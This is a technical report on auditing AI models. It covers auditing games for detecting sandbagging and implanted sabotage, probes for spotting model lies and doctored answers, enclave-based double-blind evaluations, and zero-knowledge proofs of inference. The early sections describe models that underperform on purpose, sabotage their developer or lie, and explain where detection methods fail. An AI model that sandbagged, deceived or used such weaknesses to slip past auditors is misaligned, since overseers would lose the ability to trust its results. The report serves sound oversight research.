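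The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example from the test restored a sandbagger to full performance, which exposed the one sandbagger the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for proving it, but removing it may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

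The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that the promising methods need deeper access than companies often give outside evaluators. That access need not include the weights, since probes need only activations and a company can fine-tune a model for an evaluator through an API.

Prompting probably did so much worse here because sandbagging is harder to detect from a model's outputs than the behaviors in *AuditBench*. Those models did things that an auditor could notice or that the models might mention in their answers. The only visible sign of sandbagging is poor performance, which could also mean that the model is weak.

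The difficulty also depends on how much the researchers have trained the model to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models at Anthropic. The auditors identified all three that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the benign ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage.

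*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a weakness that all these games share. Researchers implant the behaviours with narrow training, so it's unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find behaviours that arise on their own. Casper and colleagues could fairly reply that black-box tools haven't yet been shown to work on naturally occurring deception, but neither have white-box tools.

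A fair comparison should also let auditors who see a model's internals talk to the model, because anyone who can see activations can almost certainly prompt it too. For this reason, *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives its auditing agent the readings from white-box tools alongside the model's replies.

### Access, data and compute

Most of these games fix the auditor's budget and vary the tools. Goyal, Cen and Ho asked how far more data or computing power could make up for having little access. They simulated audits by training a probe, in this case a small neural network, to give a verdict from whatever the auditor can see.

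The researchers trained probes at every combination of access level ℓ, number of queries n and number of probe parameters p, and P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score they achieved at each. At ℓ = 0, the probe receives only the model's output. At ℓ = 1, it also receives logits or the probabilities computed from them. Each further level adds the activations of one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers then drew level curves, which join combinations with the same score.

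If an audit with low access and many queries is as good as one with deep access and few queries, the auditor can trade access for queries. A company that refuses to share activations could then offer a larger query allowance instead. But if more queries never raise the score at a given level of access, a larger allowance would not make up for the missing activations.

**Fairness gaps.** The auditor estimates how differently a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups:

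Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and measured the average error of a probe's estimates of the gap between two groups' approval rates. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, for example, the gap is 0.15. With moderately large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

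The gap between two groups' rates of yes outputs depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without access to the internals. If the model outputs yes for about half of each group, an estimate from 100 queries, 50 per group, will typically be off by about 0.1. With 10,000 queries, the typical error falls to about 0.01.

When a regulator asks a lender's model about an applicant it would reject, the lender could secretly send back the model's answer for a similar applicant it would approve. Goyal and colleagues simulated this trick with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they returned the answer for the closest case with the opposite prediction and a similar level of confidence.

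The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had, up to 1,400 per model. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably preserves details that later layers discard.

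Access clearly mattered most in this task, and queries couldn't replace it. But even with these gains, the average score was only about 0.69, which indicates weak detection. The average includes auditors with very little data, and about 100 queries per model gave most of the benefit of more data.

The last task, detecting lies, used four real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it got right without those instructions. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

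| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are average AUROC scores. The first is the 0.90 minus the average gain of 0.17 from extra transcripts. Thirty times as much data almost makes up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. So an auditor gets most of the benefit from the layer nearest the output.

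How well reply text substitutes for a model's internals also depends on the model. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a regulator who based an access rule on Gemma might require too little access to Mistral.

The trade is less favorable than it looks because every transcript was labeled as a lie or not. Reliable labels are harder to get than queries, and an auditor who suspects an unknown kind of deception won't have any such labels.

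Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data. In one, a model denied knowing something because the user had said they wanted to do harm. In another, it changed its answer to a multiple-choice question under the same kind of pressure. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access to the hidden layers and the maximum amount of data. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing (0.49 and 0.47).

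More access sometimes lowered the probe's scores. On the changed answers, it scored highest when it had only the reply and its probabilities, and did worse as it got hidden layers. More data also tended to lower the scores. This is probably because a probe with rich information learns the peculiarities of its training examples. Here it may have learned to recognise that someone had told the model to lie, which doesn't help when the model lies for another reason. An auditor who tested such a probe only on the kinds of lies it was trained on would trust it far too much.

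The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks have fewer than 900 parameters each and take only five inputs, so their results may not carry over to frontier models. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the scores. But a real auditor might find better methods than these probes, and can choose each question based on the last answer. The study also didn't test access beyond activations, so it doesn't show whether an auditor with gradients, fine-tuning or the weights would do better.

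### Holding the weights and computing on them

The important question for companies is which of these methods would require them to give the weights away. Casper and colleagues list ten techniques for examining a model itself, and de facto white-box access allows all ten. Only copying the model requires the weights. The table shows which of the methods in these experiments require the weights.

| Method | What the company's server has to allow |
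|---|---|
| Prompting | text in, text out |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling, raw text completion | control over the format of the prompt and the start of the reply |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, logit lens | reading activations, or running the tool on the server and returning the result |
| Steering a model, for example towards honesty | changing activations while the model runs |
| Gradient-guided attacks | computing gradients on the server |
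| Fine-tuning | training a copy on the auditor's examples |

Arrangements that keep the weights in place can therefore support all these methods in principle, but the company has to build the interface. Casper and colleagues say that designing one that is flexible, comprehensive and secure is an open problem. They mention a proposal in which auditors write tests using full access to a mock model, then submit the tests to run on the real one.

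Serving raw activations also reveals the model's width, which equals the length of each activation vector. But an auditor may not need the raw vectors. In the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues averaged each hidden layer over the reply and compressed the average to 256 numbers. They did this to keep the probes small, but a company could do the same to hide the model's width. If its server always applied the same linear compression, the auditor would find at most 256 independent directions, however wide the model is.

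Sparse autoencoders are harder to use on a closed model. The experiments used open models for which other people had already published autoencoders, but an auditor of a closed model would have to collect a huge number of activations to train an autoencoder, or rely on the company's own.

Auditors who hold the weights still have some advantages, because they can run tests without the company watching, repeat them years later, and try methods that the interface's designers didn't anticipate. They can't tell whether the company has moved on to a later checkpoint, but they know that each result came from the weights and input they used, because they did the computation themselves.

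An auditor who works through the company's server has to trust that the activations it receives are the ones it requested. This makes the manipulation task more important than its tiny classifiers might suggest. Activations helped the probe in that task, but the simulated developer only sent genuine activations from the wrong input. A dishonest developer could try to fabricate activations that fit the right input, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this would require a more sophisticated probe and checks across many samples. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs are meant to solve this problem by letting the auditor check the computation without holding the weights.

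## Running an audit inside secure hardware: the enclave pilots

An enclave is a secure part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Inside one, an auditor can test a company's model without seeing its weights, and the company can't see the tests. This was mostly a proposal for years, but since 2024 researchers have run a few small audits this way, and in 2026 Google allowed one on a model whose weights really are secret.

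### How an enclave hides data and identifies its code

Encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it from memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how an enclave prevents this. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud provider that copied the memory would get scrambled data. The chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops. Some Intel and AMD processors support enclaves, and Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU (the kind of chip that runs large models) to do so.

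This secrecy doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the weights to somebody, so both sides need proof of which program is running. The chip provides it through attestation, a signed statement of what code is in the enclave. The statement consists mostly of hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before passing control to it, from the firmware up to the audit program. The chip signs the list of hashes, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.

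Whoever checks the statement sends the enclave a random number to include in it, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys and puts the public key in the statement. Anyone can encrypt data with that key, but only that enclave, running that code, can decrypt it.

A hash identifies the program an enclave runs but doesn't reveal what the program does. If the source code is public, the auditor can build the program from it and compare hashes. This works only if building the same source twice gives an identical file, which takes some care to arrange.

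### The audit step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model refuses 500 dangerous questions, and wants to keep the questions secret.

1. The company and the auditor agree on the code that will run and on what may leave the enclave, in this case only the refusal rate.
2. The company encrypts its weights with a key that it keeps. The auditor does the same with the questions.
3. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
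4. The enclave sends out its signed statement. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the agreed code.
5. If everything matches, each side locks its key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. If a single hash differs, the company withholds its key and the encrypted weights stay useless.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions and runs the test.
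7. It releases the refusal rate with a second signed statement, which binds together the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the result. Then it shuts down and its memory key disappears.

Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets any more, but both still have to trust somebody.

| Who | No longer has to trust | Still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company | the auditor or the cloud provider with its weights | the chip maker, and its own reading of the agreed code |
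| The auditor | the company to run the test honestly or forget the questions | the chip maker, and the company's word that these are the weights it uses |
| A reader of the result | the company's account of the score | the chip maker, and the auditor's choice of questions |

The whole arrangement depends on trusting the chip maker. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could produce valid-looking statements for an enclave that doesn't keep its contents secret. The lowest-level firmware is also closed, so the auditor can't rebuild it. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the closed firmware matters less than it seems, because every customer gets the same version and a cloud provider can't slip a special one into a single audit. In their view, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees.

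Enclave audits assume the hardware has no serious flaws, and researchers keep finding some. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) mention side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing, as well as active interference with a running enclave and attacks that confuse the processor about where data sits in memory. An attacker who can physically tamper with the machine has more options than one who only has its administrator's password. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology isn't sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) adds that attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors in the code it identifies.

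But the risk from physical attacks depends heavily on who houses the machine. If the enclave runs in the company's own data centre, physical attacks are a weak reason for the company to refuse the audit, because a thief would gain little that he couldn't get by attacking the company's other machines, which already hold the same weights. The auditor bears the added risk, because a company that could break into the enclave could read the questions or forge the result, and so has good reason to want the machine somewhere else.

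### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data without its owner handing it over, ran the first cross-organisation test on H100 enclaves in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately tiny experiment. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for AISI's secret tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an H100.

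Each side first posted a mock version of its asset, in the same format but with invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks and submitted it with rules on who could see the results. The real model and questions went into the enclave only after Anthropic and AISI had read and approved the code.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all of the other 27 minutes reaching agreement. Participants complained about how much technical detail they had to look at. Some wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

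Both the model and the questions were public, so neither organisation had anything at stake. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real audit, and Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, nevertheless concluded from this and an earlier pilot that model owners could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses. That conclusion was premature. OpenMined later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the 2024 test had not reached the central milestone of two organisations protecting assets that were actually confidential.

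### Google's pilot with a secret model

In 2026, Google DeepMind had outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud, using OpenMined's software. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the test that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model, one of Google's smaller ones, ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used questions from MLCommons, the industry consortium that publishes the AILuminate safety benchmark. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered topics including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context. Both evaluators wanted secrecy at least as much as Google did, because with only contracts and promises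 not to keep logs, they would have to trust a company not to train on their questions.

The pilot also had to deal with secret code. Step 1 above requires both sides to read the program, but the code that runs Gemini reveals how Gemini works. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts, and that the software check that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions do things like adding two arrays of numbers, and none of them can send data anywhere. The idea is that the functions are public, and a company's secrets lie in how it combines them. An evaluator can't see what the hidden code does with the questions, but knows it can't send them out.

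In practice, some code ran in the enclave that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against a list, because Gemini relies on proprietary functions that the team judged would take too much engineering to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. Isaac and colleagues wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is true if the uninspected code and Google's verification service behaved as described. The evaluators had much better protection than an ordinary API gives, but they still had to trust Google.

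The pilot also gave AVERI's staff only black-box access to the model, though with secret questions. They decrypted the model's replies and graded them. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the set-up in detail but don't give Gemini's scores, so the pilot is more useful for judging whether an enclave audit can run than how safe the model is.

### *Attestable Audits* and the cost at frontier scale

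Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype that puts its results and signed statements in a public log so that outsiders can check it. They ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so they had to use a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, each rounded from 16 bits to 4 to save memory. Inside the enclave, they ran the model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and resistance to toxic requests, and they compared the enclave with ordinary machines.

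| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave barely changed the scores. With 500 questions, the gap of about one point between the first two columns could easily be chance, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger difference from the GPU's scores mostly to the rounding and shorter context. The main problem is cost. By their prices, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They give the second figure as 21.7, but that compares the GPU with a processor that has no enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU, so a 400-token answer would take more than three and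 a half minutes.

Nearly all of that comes from running a language model without a GPU. Enclaves that include one add far less, and Trask, Messing and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of under 5% extra computing. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a report from the enclave vendor Tinfoil, describes work that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain did on Tinfoil's platform with GLM-5.1, an open model of about 744 billion parameters. On eight GPUs, ordinary use of the model was about 7% slower inside the enclave, and reading its activations raised the slowdown to about 33%. A GPU normally records the instructions for producing a token and replays them. The tool that copies out activations makes the processor issue each instruction separately, and inside an enclave every message between processor and GPU needs encrypting. Tinfoil has a commercial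 interest in these figures, though its explanation is plausible. A slowdown of about a third is also acceptable for an audit that lasts a few days.

Size may be a bigger obstacle. Frontier models have grown past a trillion parameters and run across many machines, but Trask, Messing and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work. According to the write-up of the 2024 pilot, larger clusters add a new risk, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away. It added that nobody knows how well current chips withstand a determined attacker, so new ones may be necessary.

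### Exploring when the code is fixed in advance

Auditors rarely know at the start what they're looking for. The AISI team that looked for sandbagging models, for example, had to try one method after another. If two organisations must approve each new script and approval takes 27 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, an auditor who wants to try 40 ideas will spend 18 hours waiting. The company can also work out from the scripts what the auditor suspects, and can reject them. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's process let model owners approve or deny every research question, and suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important ones.

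Mock models help a little, since the auditor can debug against them without asking anyone. But a mock doesn't have the real model's faults, so the auditor can't find those faults by exploring it.

A more promising idea is to have both sides approve a set of tools once and then let the auditor use them freely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, proposes a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" inside the enclave. It would give auditors analytical signals from the model's computations but not the weights themselves. Pour Demain's similar design, as McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, lets an auditor:

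- capture activations;
- steer the model by changing them;
- see which specialised parts of the model handle each token;
- compute gradients with respect to the input.

Those functions cover most of what the white-box auditors did in the auditing games, apart from fine-tuning. In both designs, a separate stage controls what may leave the enclave.

*INTCC* (2026), a general framework for interactive work with enclaves, goes further by splitting the system in two. The auditor would type commands in an open part that can change at any time, while the sensitive data stays in a sealed part with a fixed, attested program. The sealed part labels data by sensitivity and releases results only through approved functions. It also produces a proof that the session followed the rules, without revealing the auditor's steps. If this works for AI audits, it would remove the worry that the company is watching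 the auditor's work.

Most of this is still at the proposal stage. The ICML paper's abstract describes the interface as a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested. It describes the underlying enclave technology as production-ready, which is a more favorable assessment than ANSSI's. Pour Demain has run an activation-reading tool inside an enclave, but on a model whose weights were already public.

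### Rules on what may leave

The more freely an auditor can explore, the more the company depends on egress control, meaning the rules on what information may leave the enclave and how much. The simplest rule is a daily cap on the amount, and its usefulness and limits can be calculated.

If a model's weights fill one terabyte and an enclave lets out at most 10 megabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance for weights would need 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to copy them. If the company stores 16 bits per weight, a rougher copy at 4 bits per weight, the precision of the Llama model in *Attestable Audits*, would still take 68 years. The company has to apply the limit to all auditors combined, because 50 auditors with separate allowances could together take the full terabyte in five and a half years.

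The same cap does not protect the model's architecture. The number of layers and the width each fit in two bytes. An activation vector of 4,000 numbers takes 16 kilobytes, so the auditor could take out 625 of them a day, and the length of just one reveals the width. The cap does not protect hazardous information either, because ten megabytes holds well over a million words, and a working method for getting past a model's safeguards might fit on a page.

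For these secrets, the company has to control the kind of output, which means reading the code. Even if the only output allowed is a refusal rate with one decimal place, a program could look up the number of layers, find 61, and report a refusal rate of 6.1%. This would be visible in the code but not in the output, which is why both sides approve the program in advance. Any relaxation of that approval requires stricter limits on the form of the results. For example, the interface could return a probe's verdict and keep the activations inside.

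Some information leaks without passing through the exit. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that companies consider even the size of the weights file sensitive, and encryption doesn't hide a file's size. The company can disguise the size by padding the file.

A cap on output therefore almost completely prevents theft of the weights, which is the most serious fear, as long as the enclave stays secure. Companies that object to enclave audits because of weight theft have a weak case. They have a better case when they worry about exposing their architecture and training methods, which one careless output can reveal.

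### What an enclave audit leaves open about internal use

An enclave audit can reliably show what a model can do and tends to do, because the auditor knows that the test really ran and that the company never saw the questions. But the enclave contains only what the company and the auditor put into it, so the audit doesn't show the overseer which models run inside the company, what tasks and permissions they have, how much of the research they carry out, or whether they have misbehaved. Enclaves don't give evaluators access to companies' live internal systems, which most outside evaluations so far have also lacked, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

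In principle, an auditor could use the same software to query a company's records. In 2023 OpenMined let outside researchers study how the French video site Dailymotion recommends videos. The researchers wrote code against mock data, Dailymotion approved it, and the code ran on real data that the researchers never saw. They found that the site didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. An AI company could offer its agents' activity logs in the same way. But attestation would prove only that the agreed code ran on the file the company loaded, so the hashes would still match if the company had left out a month of logs.

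Attestation could contribute most by showing whether the audited model is the one in use. Beers and Toner listed a defence against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one among the features for future set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues designed one. In their scheme, the model runs in an enclave both during the audit and when people use it afterwards. Before the model starts, the enclave fetches the audit's signed statement from the public log, hashes the weights it has received, and stops if the hash doesn't match the statement. Each reply then comes with a statement that ties together the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. The scheme is for customers, but an overseer could use it to check the replies that a company's own engineers and agents receive.

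The scheme as built has one weakness. When a model is too big for the audit enclave, the company can have the audit run on a copy with rounded weights and deploy the full version. The enclave attests that the copy was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

Attested machines are already used in production. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a service on Google's cloud, with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, that lets outside researchers verify Apple's privacy commitments. Apple says the service can operate at global scale. Anthropic has published research with the security firm Pattern Labs on confidential inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read users' data. Anthropic's reasons include protecting its weights from theft, so at least one frontier company has its own motive to build the technology an overseer would need.

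Internal use would still be a hard case. Any further training changes the weights, and even a small change to the weights produces a completely different hash. A company that updates its internal models every few days would cause a mismatch each time, and the overseer couldn't tell from the hash whether an update had made the model dangerous or only fixed a spelling habit. Instructions, tools and passwords are outside the weights, so the attested software would have to include them too.

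A statement from one machine also provides no evidence about the others. If a company runs its models on 40 clusters and 38 of them attest to the audited model, the overseer has excellent evidence about those 38. But it needs a count of the company's chips from some other source to learn that the other two exist.

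## Proving a test result without showing the model: zero-knowledge audits

An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust the chip maker's signature, but cryptographic proofs remove that dependence. The company runs the model on its own machines and attaches a mathematical proof that it did the computation correctly. The auditor checks the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. As of 2024, researchers had done this for language models with up to about 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). By November 2026, they had done it for a model with 400 billion, though with large caveats.

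### A commitment and a proof in small numbers

The company starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to one exact model without revealing the model. Suppose the whole model is the formula y = w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the inputs and the secret weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. A plain hash wouldn't hide such small weights, because an outsider could hash every likely pair and look for a match. The company therefore mixes a random number r into the commitment to each weight w. One standard recipe, the Pedersen commitment, looks like this with toy numbers:

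C = 4^w × 9^r mod 23

"Mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. The company picks the random numbers 5 and 4, and publishes C₁ = 4² × 9⁵ mod 23 = 13 and C₂ = 4³ × 9⁴ mod 23 = 16. The 13 doesn't reveal the weight, because a weight of 1 with the random number 1 also gives 13 (4 × 9 = 36, and 36 mod 23 = 13).

The auditor now asks for the output at a = 1, b = 2. The company answers 8 and also reveals R = 5a + 4b = 13, a combination of its random numbers. The auditor compares two calculations:

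- from the commitments: C₁¹ × C₂² = 13 × 256 = 3,328, which leaves a remainder of 16;
- from the answer: 4⁸ × 9¹³, which also leaves 16.

The two results match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so C₁^a × C₂^b equals 4^(w₁a + w₂b) × 9^R. The auditor now knows that the committed weights give 8, and has learned nothing else about them. If the company had answered 7 with the same R, the second calculation would have given 4.

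With numbers this small, the company could still cheat by trying values of R until the false answer passed (R = 9 works for 7). Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to find such an R in a realistic amount of time.

The proof hides the weights, but the outputs can still reveal them. The answers to two questions would reveal both weights of this toy model, with or without a proof, because they give two equations in two unknowns. The attack on logits works for the same reason, and attaching proofs to an API's answers would not stop it.

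### From one formula to a whole model

A language model also rounds numbers, multiplies activations together and applies functions such as exponentials. To prove all this, the company rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, show how to do it for rounding. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the company shows that

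2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 17/5, this gives 39 = 10 × 3 + 9, so b = 3. Without the limit on r, b = 2 and r = 19 would also pass. For exponentials, the company shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

The proof system then packs the equations into polynomials and checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the random point comes from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false claim will almost certainly fail the check, so the auditor can check a huge computation by looking at a small part of it. A zero-knowledge proof also uses random numbers to mask the values the auditor sees, so they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. Most of the systems below use zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that the auditor can check without exchanging further messages with the company.

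A full audit takes five steps:

1. The company commits to its weights and publishes the fingerprint.
2. The auditor chooses the test questions. Choosing them after the commitment prevents the company from training the model on them first.
3. The company runs the model on the questions and records the intermediate numbers.
4. For each answer, it produces a proof that the model with this fingerprint gives this answer to this question.
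5. The auditor checks the proofs, confirms that they all carry the same fingerprint, and calculates the score.

The company can also keep the model's answers private and prove only the final score, but this takes more computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, the public part of the proof consists of the model's architecture, the test texts, the commitment and the claimed score.

Zero-knowledge audits protect less than enclaves in two respects. The company runs the test itself, so it sees the questions, and the auditor can't safely use them again. The auditor also needs to know what computation the proof covers, and in most of these systems that means knowing the model's architecture.

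### The first demonstrations

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested their system, ZKAudit, on MobileNet, an image classifier small enough for a phone, and on a small model that recommends films. ZKAudit covers training as well as use. The company commits to its training data, proves that it trained the weights on that data, and then answers questions about the data or the weights.

Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on how precise the arithmetic was. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. An audit of whether the film recommender was unfairly burying an item cost $0.42 with 600 samples, enough to estimate the item's rank to within 5 percentage points. Narrowing that to 1 point took 14,979 samples and $10.59, because an estimate five times as precise needs 25 times the data. Checking about 1,000 flower pictures for copyrighted images cost $108. The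 proof costs for complete training runs are estimates, and not all of those proofs were generated.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for proving test scores that converts almost any model into provable form. A small image classifier took 3.1 seconds to prove. The largest language model tested, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file to generate the proof. Each generated token needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine, although several machines can share the work. South and colleagues concluded that the system was too slow for frontier models.

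### How far the proofs have come

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare also worked on it, and that they tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only some of its parameters, about 17 billion of 400 billion. FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens of this model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours, according to Anthropic's report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

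*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces proofs for longer texts on a 32-billion-parameter model. The table compares these systems with two others. All the timings come from developers or researchers using different hardware, so they are better for showing the scale of progress than for ranking the systems.

| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
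| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | one token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion | one run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024-token request | about 9 s each, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the source of the zkLLM timings, proposes a check that takes less computation. The company commits to every activation, then opens a few at random along with the weights that produced them. Each check takes 12 milliseconds but reveals some of the model's weights, so the method suits open models better than secret ones. Sable isn't zero-knowledge either. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed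 model's weights.

FlashProve is fast enough to make a modest audit practical. If an auditor asks 500 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, the proofs take about 78 minutes to generate on one H100 GPU, fill 9.4 gigabytes, and take under two and a half hours to check on an ordinary processor. Proving everything a company's models write is much less practical, because FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software takes to process the same text, according to Help Net Security. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), based on much smaller models, similarly recommends full proofs for occasional audits and sampling or enclaves for heavy traffic.

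FlashProve is not yet ready for use on frontier models. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, while an AI agent working on code may read hundreds of pages. The largest frontier models are also more than twice the size of Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae reports that the proofs hide the weights but not the architecture, and that the time needed to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a model whose weights anyone can download, and has announced no plans to use it for Claude.

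### A proof about a near-copy

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while companies run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the output of an integer version of the model, and that version doesn't always choose the same next token as the original.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model picks a different most likely token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token independently had a 93.2% chance of matching, the chance that a whole 100-token reply would match is 0.932^100, or about 1 in 1,100. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the integer version at every token. A company that had done nothing wrong would therefore fail a check that required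 every token to match on nearly every long reply.

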